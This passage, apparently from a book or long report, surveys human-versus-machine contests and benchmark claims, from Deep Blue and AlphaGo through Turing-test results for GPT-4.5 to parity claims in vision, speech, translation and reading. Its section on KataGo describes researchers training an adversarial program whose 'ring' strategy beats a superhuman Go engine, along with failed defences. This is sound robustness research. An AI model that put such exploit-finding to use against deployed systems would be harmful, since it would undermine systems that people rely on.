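The Associated Press reported in *Kasparov Wants Rematch With Ibm* that Kasparov had challenged IBM to another ten games and that its designers would not commit. IBM never agreed. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed Deep Blue's chips, later bought the rights to the chip to take up the challenge himself. Quah (2000) reported in *In a Deep Blue funk over Kasparov* that Hsu then published an open letter saying Kasparov had backed out.

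Six games are few, so a third match would have been useful. Deep Blue won two of them, one when Kasparov resigned a drawn position and the other when he blundered on his seventh move. The match is good evidence that Deep Blue played at about Kasparov's level, but not that it was the stronger player. The psychologist Chabris (1997) went further and ranked it among the greatest players of all time. Later matches were less ambiguous. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title, drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz in 2002 and lost 4–2 to a newer version in 2006. Programs on ordinary phones can now beat any human player.

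### How Deep Blue searched

Deep Blue chose its moves by looking ahead through the legal moves in a position, the replies to each, and the replies to those. At the end of each line, it scored the position with a formula based on features such as king safety and the arrangement of the pawns. It then worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose its best move, and played the move that led to the best score it could force.

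*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a machine with 480 special chess chips and a scoring formula with more than 8,000 features. In its longer searches during the 1997 match, the machine examined an average of 126 million positions a second, or about 23 billion in three minutes. At that rate it could cover the possible continuations to a depth of about six moves by each player, and it followed forced sequences further. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) puts the human rate at two positions a second.

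Many people concluded from this method that chess had been a poor proxy for general intelligence. Fogel, Hays and colleagues (2004), in *A Self-Learning Evolutionary Chess Program*, argue that chess programs had improved mainly because computers got faster, and not through anything one might call artificial intelligence. That understates the role of programming, because after 1996 Campbell and colleagues judged that Deep Blue already searched well enough, and they spent most of the next year on its scoring formula, with a grandmaster's help. But the knowledge they added was about chess, and people had supplied it. A person who plays like Kasparov has learned the game with a brain that can also learn other things, so the skill is some evidence of wider ability. Deep Blue could not have played checkers without a new program.

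### Watson on Jeopardy!

IBM's next challenge involved language. In the American quiz show Jeopardy!, the host reads a clue, often with a pun or an oblique reference, and the first contestant to press a buzzer gets to answer. In February 2011 the show broadcast a two-game match in which IBM's Watson played Brad Rutter, who had won more money on the show than anyone else, and Ken Jennings, who had once won 74 games in a row. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600.

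The dispute was about the buzzer. Contestants cannot buzz until the host has finished reading the clue, when a staff member activates the buzzers and a light comes on. Anyone who presses too early is locked out for a quarter of a second. Watson received the clue as text when the other two contestants saw it. It also received an electronic signal when the buzzers went live, and could then press its button within about a hundredth of a second. IBM pointed out that people can anticipate the moment by listening to the host, which Watson couldn't do. Good players beat the light this way, but not every time, and Jennings said afterwards that human reflexes were no match for the machine's consistency.

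Buzzer speed matters because champions know most of the answers. Suppose three players each know 90% of them and one always buzzes first. That player will answer 90% of the clues and leave the other two to share the rest, even though all three know the same amount. A fairer comparison of knowledge would have had every contestant write down an answer to every clue. Watson still had to find the right answer within a few seconds and determine whether its confidence was high enough to buzz, and no earlier system could have done that at this level. It also made mistakes no champion would make, such as answering "Toronto" in the US cities category.

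IBM promoted Watson as a future assistant for doctors. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a project to use it in cancer treatment and then shelved it, and IBM sold most of its Watson health business in 2022. Watson's success at answering quiz questions had poorly predicted how useful it would be in a hospital.

### AlphaGo and Lee Sedol

After Deep Blue's victory, people who wanted a harder test often named Go. Go has far more possible moves than chess, and it is difficult to write a formula for who is ahead. The astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen player, told the New York Times in 1997 that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at it. Nineteen years later, in March 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in Seoul.

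AlphaGo used two neural networks, programs that adjust themselves to fit examples. One had learned from human games to suggest promising moves, and had then improved by playing against itself. The other estimated which side was winning. Together they let AlphaGo search a small number of good sequences of moves instead of nearly all of them, and DeepMind said AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had. In the second game it played a move that commentators at first took for a mistake and later admired. AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human player choosing that move at about 1 in 10,000.

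People argued much less about this result than about Deep Blue's. Lee had expected to win easily because he judged AlphaGo by games it had played five months earlier, so he had prepared for a weaker opponent. He won the fourth game with an unexpected move that AlphaGo answered badly. The top-ranked player at the time was not Lee but Ke Jie of China, and a stronger version of AlphaGo beat him 3–0 in May 2017. After losing the third game, which decided the match, Lee said that the defeat was his own and not humanity's. When he retired in 2019, he described AI as an entity that nobody could defeat.

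### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. In *Machines Who Think*, her history of the field, Pamela McCorduck wrote that each time a computer did something new, such as play good checkers, many critics said that it wasn't thinking. Hofstadter popularised a shorter version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet," which he credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Tesler later said that his remark had been about intelligence, not AI. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that whenever researchers worked out a piece of intelligence, it stopped seeming magical and people called it just a computation.

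One explanation is that people want to believe humans are special and change the test to protect that belief. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) attributes this view to Hofstadter. The view has some experimental support. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found that people who had just read about advances in AI rated the attributes that set humans apart from machines as more essential to being human. But their subjects were judging what makes someone human, not whether chess requires intelligence.

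The other explanation is that people learn something from how the machine won. Before 1997 only human minds had been seen to play chess of that standard, so it was reasonable to guess that it required one, but Deep Blue's win showed that it didn't. Hofstadter changed his mind for this reason. In 1996, after the first match, he told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't, because a machine could bypass thinking just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. A year later the computer scientist Drew McDermott used the same comparison to argue the opposite, writing that to deny that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because its wings don't flap.

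Both explanations predict that people will downgrade chess after losing at it, so the downgrading alone cannot show which is right. Three kinds of evidence could, and the first is timing, because an objection made long before the machine won is unlikely to be an excuse for losing. Berliner, who had spent six years on a chess program, complained in 1980 that programs which searched every line approached the game quite differently from human masters. In 1990 John McCarthy compared computer chess to what genetics would be if geneticists had given up science to breed fruit flies for racing. Both men had given their careers to AI, so neither wanted to protect human pride.

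Another useful test is whether critics apply their reasons consistently. Someone who dismissed Deep Blue because it searched billions of positions should have been more impressed by AlphaGo, which searched far fewer and had learned much of its skill. If that person dismissed AlphaGo too, but for a new reason, the wish to protect human status becomes the more likely explanation. The new reason might still be a good one, though, since AlphaGo could play only Go.

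The most useful evidence is what else the machine can do. If chess was a bad test, a program that passes it should be no better than before at other tasks that need intelligence in people. This was true of Deep Blue, so the second explanation seems better for chess. Later tests have to be checked separately, because there is no such reason to discard a test if a system passes it by a method that also works on many others. Researchers could ask people how much intelligence a task requires, after telling some of them that a machine can do it and others how the machine does it. If learning that a machine can do the task lowered the ratings as much as learning how, people would be reacting to the loss rather than learning from the method.

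The AI effect does not change the results. Chess programs play better than people whether or not chess is a sign of intelligence. After 1997, people changed their beliefs about what else a machine that plays at that level could do.

### Moravec's paradox

Hofstadter's mistake about chess was part of a wider one. Many early researchers assumed that if computers could do what educated adults found hard, such as proving theorems, they would soon manage what any child can do. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that programmers could fairly easily get a computer to match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but could hardly get one to see and move as well as a one-year-old. Brooks and Minsky had made similar points, and the observation is now called Moravec's paradox.

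Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve how animals see and move, so people do both without noticing any effort. Abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old, by his estimate, and people are still bad at it, so a machine does not have to be very good to match them. How hard a task feels to a person is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to build a machine that can do it. In both the Deep Blue and AlphaGo matches, a member of the team sat at the board and made the machine's moves by hand.

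The paradox is hard to dispute as a description of AI in 1988, but it is weaker as a law. Arvind Narayanan argues that it reflects which problems researchers find worth working on, and does not predict which will turn out to be easy. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, or hard for both, but researchers tend to ignore them. Computers have also become good at some skills that evolved long ago, such as recognising faces, while robots still struggle with housework. For the threshold model, the paradox is a reason to expect machines' abilities to be uneven. If the order in which machines acquire skills has little to do with how difficult people find them, a win at the hardest human game is no evidence that machines can already do easier things.

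### Beating superhuman Go programs

A machine's ability can be uneven even within one game. By 2022 the best freely available Go program was KataGo, which used methods developed from AlphaGo's and was far stronger than any professional. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. Their program had unlimited access to KataGo's responses, while KataGo stayed fixed. The first strategy it found was to trick KataGo into ending the game early, which won on a technicality under scoring rules written for computers. Go players objected that this was hardly winning.

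The second strategy won by ordinary captures. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The attacking program let KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring from outside. A decent human player would see the danger, but KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings strong enough to be superhuman, but it was weak at Go in general and lost easily to amateurs.

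People could learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 out of 15 against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help. The attack also worked against other leading programs, though less reliably.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In 2024 several of the same researchers tested that defence and two others. A newly trained attacker beat the updated KataGo in 91% of games. The second defence was to alternate repeatedly between training an attacker and retraining KataGo against it, but a new attacker still won 81% of games. An attacker won 78% against the third, a program with a different kind of neural network. The defences stopped some of the old attacks, but most of the successful new ones were further variations on the ring.

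Whether KataGo is superhuman therefore depends on the combining rule, as it did for the invented system with the poor laundry score. KataGo is well above every professional if its results are averaged over the games people normally play, but below a good amateur if it is judged by its worst result against any strategy an opponent might choose. Human champions have weaknesses too, but a professional who lost to the ring once would look out for it in the next game. KataGo's network stays the same until somebody retrains it. The matches of 1979 to 2016 could not have exposed a fault like this, because the champions were trying to win by playing well.

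## Claims to have passed the Turing test, 1991 to 2025

The champions in those matches knew they were facing a machine. In Turing's imitation game, the interrogator has to decide which player is the machine, so the result is an opinion about who seems human. Public contests of this kind began in 1991, when the businessman Hugh Loebner offered an annual prize for the most human-like program.

### The Loebner Prize

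*Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first contest, which Shieber helped to referee at the Computer Museum in Boston. The organisers thought no program stood a chance in an open-ended conversation, so they added two restrictions. Each program or person discussed one topic, announced beforehand, and the judges had to chat naturally, without "trickery or guile". Ten judges, recruited through a newspaper advertisement and chosen because they were not computer experts, typed to six programs and two people for about seven minutes each. They ranked all eight from least to most human and drew a line where they thought the machines ended and the people began.

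On average, the judges ranked both people above every program, but five of the ten judged the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, to be human. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", so ignoring a question or producing nonsense fit the topic. Its main technique, taken from ELIZA, was to repeat the judge's words with the pronouns swapped. Three judges mistook one of the two people, Cynthia Clay, for a computer. Her topic was Shakespeare, and at least one of the three thought no human could know so much about him.

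Shieber asked Weintraub how he would expose his own program as a machine. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see if the program repeated it later, and asking the same question several times, but the rules forbade both. Shieber concluded that the contest rewarded "cheap tricks like parrying and insertion of random typing errors". He compared it to a prize for human-powered flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time, which somebody would have won by jumping with springs on his shoes. With another contest only a year away, competitors would have had time to build bigger springs but not to invent the wing.

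Weintraub won four of the first five contests. After 1991 he advertised his program as the "first to pass the Turing Test". It had fooled half the judges, which would support his claim if fooling 30% were enough. The organisers dropped the single-topic rule in 1995, but the winners kept using stock replies and changes of subject. Minsky offered a reward to anyone who could stop the competition, and Loebner replied that this made Minsky a co-sponsor. The last contest took place in 2019, and nobody ever won the $100,000 that Loebner had set aside for a program that passed a full test.

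### Eugene Goostman

The most widely reported claim of a pass came in June 2014 from Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, who had organised several Turing tests. In 2008 a program called Elbot had fooled three of their twelve judges, and in 2012 Eugene Goostman, a program by Vladimir Veselov and colleagues, fooled 29%. Warwick and Shah held another test at the Royal Society in London on 6 and 7 June 2014, ending on the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. On 8 June the University of Reading's press release *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that Goostman had passed the test "for the very first time".

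Thirty judges took part. In each round a judge typed for five minutes with one person and one of five programs, side by side on a screen, and every judge talked with Goostman once. According to the release, a program passes if people mistake it for a human more than 30% of the time, and Goostman convinced 33% of the judges that it was human.

The Goostman program posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa writing in his second language. Veselov said the boy could claim to know anything, but his age made it reasonable that he didn't know everything. When one judge asked how much he weighed, the program replied that his grandfather had taught him not to give out such information, then asked where the judge was from.

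Criticism came within days. On 9 June, Techdirt's *No, A 'Supercomputer' Did NOT Pass The Turing Test* (2014) attacked the press release and the reporters who had repeated it. The university had called Goostman a supercomputer, and later changed this to "computer programme". Knight Science Journalism recorded that The Verge, a technology site, revised its headline the same day. In Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*, Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing, objected that the 30% was Turing's forecast for 2000, not a pass mark, that five minutes is too short, and that using a persona that excused poor communication bent the rules. Harnad (2014), in *Turing Testing and the Game of Life*, set a much higher standard, requiring a machine to do everything a person with a mind can do.

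The organisers' own account weakens the claim further. Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Can machines think?*, printed the ten conversations they had counted as successes. Judges could mark each partner as human, machine or "unsure". Six of the ten had marked Goostman as human and four as unsure, so the program had convinced six of the thirty judges, or 20%, and the press release was wrong. Nine successes out of thirty would have been exactly 30%, not more than 30%, so the announcement depended on counting all four unsure verdicts as successes.

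Warwick and Shah argue that a judge who is unsure has not made what Turing called "the right identification". That is a fair reading of his phrase. They also defend the persona, arguing that a program needs some character to pass as a person and that Goostman seldom revealed all of his. But a persona changes which human the program is compared with, so a program that passes for a child writing in a foreign language has at best matched such a child.

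In describing the game, Warwick and Shah quote a 1952 radio discussion in which Turing said that a considerable portion of a jury, who should not be experts on machines, "must be taken in by the pretence". When the mathematician Max Newman suggested in the same discussion that a machine would not stand any chance for a long time if no questions were barred, Turing answered, "at least 100 years". One of the experimenters later conceded on the Cambridge Blog that the result was not a pass "in the sense that Turing would have envisaged".

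### Two-party and three-party tests

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, turned the contest into a controlled experiment. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), members of the public chatted online with one hidden partner and decided whether it was a person. With the best prompt they tried, OpenAI's GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people and 22% for ELIZA. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), a smaller, more tightly controlled test with 500 participants, GPT-4 scored 54% and people 67%.

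Scores from two-party tests like these are hard to interpret, because they depend on how suspicious the interrogators are. Trusting interrogators will call even ELIZA human, and suspicious ones will mistake real people for machines, as these interrogators did about a third of the time. GPT-4's score of 54% should therefore be compared with the 67% for people, rather than with the 50% expected from guessing. Despite the paper's title, interrogators as a group could tell GPT-4 from a human to some extent.

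Jones and Bergen used Turing's three-party game in the study they released in March 2025. The interrogator talks to a person and a program at the same time, knows there is one of each, and has to pick the person. General suspicion no longer affects the result, because doubting one partner means trusting the other. An interrogator who can't tell them apart will be wrong half the time, so 50% is the natural benchmark.

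According to *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses the study's conversations to test language models as judges, each of the 284 participants was randomly assigned to be an interrogator or a hidden human for eight five-minute rounds. They played 1,023 games, typically with about eight messages each. Two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, played under two prompts. The basic prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human. The persona prompt also told it to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators judged each system to be the human.

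| | 2023, two-party | 2024, two-party | 2025, three-party |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | | | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | | | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | | | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | | | 36% |
| ELIZA | 22% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | | | 21% |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 49.7% | 54% | |
| Real people | 66% | 67% | |

ELIZA's 23% suggests that the interrogators were not just guessing or failing to pay attention, since it would then have scored about 50%. LLaMa's 56% with the persona was not statistically significantly different from chance, while GPT-4.5's 73% was well above it.

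The Goostman verdicts can be roughly rescored in the same way. Three of the thirty judges rated Goostman more human than the person it was paired with, seven gave both the same verdict, and twenty rated the person more human. If the seven had been forced to choose and guessed, Goostman would have won about 22% of the time, no better than ELIZA did in 2025.

A perfect imitation of a person would score 50%, so GPT-4.5's 73% does not make it a better imitation. Interrogators could detect a difference between the model and the people but misread it, and anyone who knew this could have picked out the machine in 73% of games by reversing their verdicts. The model fitted the interrogators' idea of how a person chats better than the people did. UC San Diego's account of the study, published when it appeared in a journal in 2026, describes this in its title, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

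The result also depends on the hidden humans. Turing intended the hidden human to help the interrogator, but organisers have given that person different instructions in different tests. RWTH Aachen's *What Role Does the Hidden Human Play in the Turing Test?* treats this inconsistency as a serious fault. Warwick and Shah asked their hidden humans only to be themselves and found several of the conversations dull, and a dull human raises the machine's score in a three-party test.

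### What a pass is evidence of

There is a good case that GPT-4.5 met Turing's original standard, which was that interrogators misidentify the machine as often as they misidentify the man in the imitation game. Jones and Bergen did not measure the rate for the man, but it would have to exceed GPT-4.5's 73% for the model to fall short, and there is no reason to expect that. GPT-4.5 also far exceeded the 30% that Turing forecast for five minutes of questioning, although 25 years later than he predicted.

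The best-known argument that meeting the standard does not show intelligence comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Maudlin's table of stored answers is a version of it. A judge can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. Block imagined programmers listing every one in which the machine's side makes sense. When the judge types an opening remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that starts with that remark and types the next line. After the judge answers, it finds one that starts with all three lines, and so on. The machine would converse as sensibly as the programmers who wrote its lines, but only by looking them up. Block thought such a machine obviously had no intelligence of its own.

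Nobody could build Block's table of sensible conversations. If a judge sends four messages of ten words each, from a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10¹²⁰ possible combinations. Even if only one in 10²⁴ made sense, the remaining 10⁹⁶ would far outnumber the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), Shieber defended the test on these grounds, arguing that a machine of realistic size that keeps passing must be doing something other than looking up answers. GPT-4.5 is certainly not such a table. Block's argument requires only that the table be possible in principle, so it still works against anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to hold a sensible conversation. But it doesn't show that passing is poor evidence of intelligence in machines people can build.

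The persona results give a more practical reason for doubt. GPT-4.5's score rose from 36% to 73% when the prompt told it what sort of person to play. The extra instructions can't have made the model more intelligent, so much of what the test measured was style. Staying in character through any conversation is itself an ability, and one that ELIZA lacks, but a test that rewards it is measuring acting.

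Interrogators also concentrated on style. In the 2023 test, Jones and Bergen found that 35% of the reasons people gave for their verdicts concerned linguistic style and 27% concerned social and emotional traits. In 2025 the most common approach was small talk about the other party's day or personal life. Few interrogators asked for anything that a person of ordinary intelligence would find hard. Knowledge can even count against a player, as it did against Clay in 1991.

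Better questioning might change the result. In 2023, interrogators who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were more accurate. In the 2025 study, accuracy was not consistently related to knowledge of these models or to how often people used chatbots. The newer models may have stopped making the mistakes that experienced users looked for. Or self-reported knowledge may be a poor measure of skill, since a person can use a chatbot every day without learning how to tell one from a human.

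Interrogators seem to do better with more time. *The Imitation Game According to Turing*, a 2025 study by Sharon Temtsin and colleagues, set no time limit and, for comparison, had people play the version of the game with a man and a woman. Interrogators identified GPT-4 as the machine in nine of ten trials, a result that *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) cites in arguing for longer and harder tests. They would do that well by guessing only about 1% of the time. But ten trials are few, and GPT-4 was an older model than GPT-4.5, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from the extra time. By contrast, *How Persona Prompting Helps AI Pass the Turing Test*, a blog post from the online guessing game Human or Not, claims that GPT-5 kept fooling people at a significant rate in 15-minute conversations. The claim is quite plausible, but a company's blog post is weak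 evidence for it.

In 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass a much harder version of the test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges each interview the machine and three people, spending two hours with each. A machine that can keep up small talk for five minutes might still contradict itself in the second hour, or fail to learn a game that the judge has just made up.

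### Why so few people noticed

The 2025 result got some press coverage, and Chen and his colleagues cited it in their Nature commentary, but it drew far less reaction than Deep Blue had. One reason is that the public had heard similar claims before. Newspapers had reported that computers fooled half a panel in 1991 and that one passed the test in 2014, and both results had turned out to be much less impressive than they seemed.

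Researchers had also largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years earlier, according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a centre at Cambridge. Language models had by then been in wide use for more than two years. People could find out what the models could do by asking them for help with real work, and five minutes of small talk added little to that. The scores had also risen gradually over several models and prompts, so there was no single dramatic match to report.

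The AI effect may partly explain why people dismissed the 2025 result, but the main objections predate it by decades. Block published his in 1981 and Shieber his in the early 1990s, when no program was close to passing. Some of the people who dismissed the result had probably never considered those objections and had expected something more impressive to follow from a pass. Turing, however, did not predict what else a machine that played the game well would be able to do.

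Jones and Bergen have stressed a different consequence, the risk that people will be deceived online. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," Jones said in Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time*, and he advised people to be less confident that strangers online are human. Bergen mentioned bots that might talk people into giving up their social security numbers. This danger exists even when a program fools fewer than 50% of people, because a fraudster who can contact a million people at almost no cost would do well by fooling one in five of them.

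## Claims of human parity on benchmarks, 2012 to 2021

During the 2010s, researchers compared machines with people on benchmarks more often than in Turing tests. To claim human parity, they had to choose questions that the machine had not seen in training, have people answer some or all of them to set a human baseline, and compare the machine's score with that baseline.

Comparing benchmark scores is more precise than asking who seems human, but when the scores are close, a small change at any step of the comparison can reverse the result. The scores were usually very close in the best-known claims, because laboratories announced parity as soon as a machine scored slightly above the human baseline.

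### Image recognition

In the ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, including water bottles and individual dog breeds. Each photograph had one official label, and a program got five guesses. Its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the best rival. Google's GoogLeNet reached 6.7% in 2014.

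*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' own account, describes how they measured human error on the benchmark, which had been unknown. Untrained people did badly because they didn't know which categories existed, so the organisers relied on two annotators who practised first. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, practised on 500 photographs and labelled 1,500 more, at about one a minute. He got 5.1% wrong. The other annotator practised on 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. Researchers later quoted the 5.1% as the human error rate and mostly left out the 12.0%.

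In February 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94%, in a paper whose title claimed to surpass "human-level performance". The Microsoft researchers said their result did not mean machines saw better than people in general, since machines still misidentified everyday objects that people recognize easily. Within days, Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google reported 4.8%.

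The gap between 4.94% and 5.1% is two or three photographs in 1,500. On a different 1,500, Karpathy's error rate could easily have been anywhere from about 4% to 6%. The choice of annotator matters even more. Compared with the second annotator, GoogLeNet was already superhuman in 2014, with an error rate of 5.8% on the photographs that annotator labelled. The organisers also calculated a combined human error rate, counting a photograph as correct if either annotator got it right. On the 204 photographs that both had labelled, this rate was 2.4%, which no system reached in 2015.

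Karpathy and GoogLeNet also made different kinds of mistakes, despite their similar scores. Over a third of Karpathy's errors came from confusing similar breeds or species, and about a quarter from not thinking of the right category. GoogLeNet was much better at telling breeds apart, but it failed on small or thin objects, photographs with colour filters, and drawings or toys, all of which caused Karpathy almost no trouble.

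Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues compared people and models more thoroughly in 2020. They tested five trained people, accepted any reasonable label, and added photographs from ImageNetV2, a new set collected by the same method as the original. Only the latest models, from 2020, matched the best of the five people. On the 590 categories of objects, which exclude animals, people still led by about 4 percentage points on the original photographs and about 10 on the new ones. People did equally well on both sets, while every model did worse on the new one. Shankar's test allowed one guess instead of five, so it doesn't prove that the 2015 claims were false by the five-guess measure. But the results suggest that the models had partly adapted to the original set of photographs.

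Shankar's team accepted several labels because the official ones are unreliable. Annotators in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) chose another label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of the photographs. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the contest's whole validation set and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. A third of the photographs had several valid labels, and 3.8% showed nothing from the 1,000 categories.

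Wrong labels can affect the scores of people and machines differently. Volkov and colleagues found a sidewinder, an American snake, labelled as a Saharan horned viper. A person who recognises the sidewinder is marked wrong, but a network trained on photographs with the same error may learn to give the wrong label and be marked right. Consistent with this explanation, correcting the labels raised accuracy by at most 1.2 points for models trained in the usual way on labelled photographs, and by 5 to 6 points for general-purpose models that handle both text and images.

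### Speech

In October 2016 Microsoft claimed human parity at transcribing American telephone calls. The test consisted of Switchboard, in which strangers discuss a set topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk freely. The standard measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words a transcriber gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words in a reference transcript.

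Researchers had long cited 4% as the human error rate, but Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced that figure to a "personal communication" whose source they could not establish. To measure the rate themselves, they added the test recordings to the weekly work of a commercial transcription firm without comment. One person typed each transcript and a second corrected it.

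IBM doubted the result and hired three transcribers with good records on earlier projects (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*). They listened to each recording three or four times, and a fourth person checked their work. The table gives both companies' word error rates. IBM's human figures come from the best of its three transcribers.

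| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| People, according to Microsoft | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| People, according to IBM | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

On Switchboard, Microsoft's system made about 21 fewer errors than Microsoft's transcribers over 21,400 words. It did slightly worse than IBM's human baseline, though the weakest of IBM's three transcribers, with an error rate of 5.6%, did slightly worse than IBM's system. The choice of baseline mattered far more on CallHome, mainly because IBM's best transcriber left out far fewer words than Microsoft's transcribers had. Microsoft's system made about 60% more errors there than IBM's best transcriber. IBM's system beat Microsoft's human figures on both Switchboard and CallHome, but Saon and colleagues did not claim parity and called it "a distant dream" for CallHome.

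Both baselines are legitimate because they describe different people. Microsoft measured professionals doing routine work, which is the right comparison for a company considering replacing its transcription service. IBM measured how well careful professionals can transcribe, which is closer to what most people would mean by a machine that hears as well as a person.

Saon and colleagues also noticed that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appeared in the training data, some in as many as eight other conversations. Speech systems are good at memorising how individuals talk, so they had an advantage on this test they would not have with a new caller. This advantage may help explain why they came so much closer to human performance on Switchboard than on CallHome.

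### Translation

In March 2018 Microsoft claimed that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. A sentence can have many good translations, so people have to judge their quality. For *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) showed bilingual crowd workers a Chinese sentence with one English version and asked them to rate from 0 to 100 how accurately it conveyed the meaning. The best system averaged 69.0 and the professional translators 68.5. The difference was not statistically significant, which was how the team defined parity.

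Microsoft released its data, and within months two academic groups had used it to test the claim. The table shows the comparison's results under a condition close to Microsoft's and under a revised one.

| What changed | Closer to Microsoft's test | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Unit judged | Single sentences: no significant difference | Whole articles: people better |
| Original language | English: no significant difference | Chinese: people better |
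| Raters | Non-experts: no significant difference | Professional translators: people better |

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested the effect of context by asking professional translators which of two versions better expressed the meaning of the Chinese. On isolated sentences, the raters preferred the machine 49.5% of the time and the human translator 41.4%, a difference that was not significant. The rest were ties. On whole articles, they preferred the machine 37% of the time and the human 52%, which was a significant difference. The professional raters therefore reversed the verdict on accuracy only when they saw whole articles.

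Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so it made mistakes that can't be seen in a single sentence. In one article about an app, the human translator always called it "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". The finding of parity had also depended on asking raters only about meaning. When Läubli and colleagues asked other professionals to judge only the quality of the English, without the Chinese, the raters significantly preferred the human version for both single sentences and whole articles.

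The other two rows of the table come from *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018). Half of the 2,001 sentences in Microsoft's test came from English news that people had translated into Chinese for an earlier contest, so Microsoft's system was translating them back into English. Translated prose tends to be simpler than original prose, so it should be easier for a machine to translate. Raters ranked the human translations significantly higher than the machine's on text first written in Chinese. On text first written in English, they ranked the machine's slightly higher, but the difference was not significant.

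Toral and colleagues found the same pattern in Microsoft's own ratings. When they kept only the sentences first written in Chinese, the crowd workers had scored the human translations significantly higher than the machine translations. This result is the most damaging to the claim because it needed no new raters or method.

Their evidence about raters is weaker. For texts originally written in Chinese, two professional translators rated the human translations well above the machine translations, while three bilingual language researchers saw a smaller gap that was not statistically significant. Five people are too few to show how professionals and non-experts differ in general, and even the two professionals often disagreed with each other. The two groups later published a joint reassessment, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho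 and colleagues, 2020), which also found that the professional translations contained significantly fewer errors than the machine translations.

### Reading

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) consists of over 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, each answered by a phrase in the paragraph. Its designers set a human baseline by comparing one crowd worker's answer to each question with other workers' answers. The answers matched exactly 82.30% of the time. In January 2018, a system from Alibaba scored 82.44% and one from Microsoft scored 82.65%. Newsweek's headline was "Robots Can Now Read Better Than Humans, Putting Millions of Jobs at Risk".

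On a test of about 9,500 questions, Alibaba's system beat the human score by 13 questions and Microsoft's by 33. The headlines relied on these exact-match scores. Exact matching also lowers human scores, because people often disagree about how much of a phrase to include. SQuAD's other official measure gives partial credit for overlapping words, and on that measure people scored 91.2% while both systems scored under 89%.

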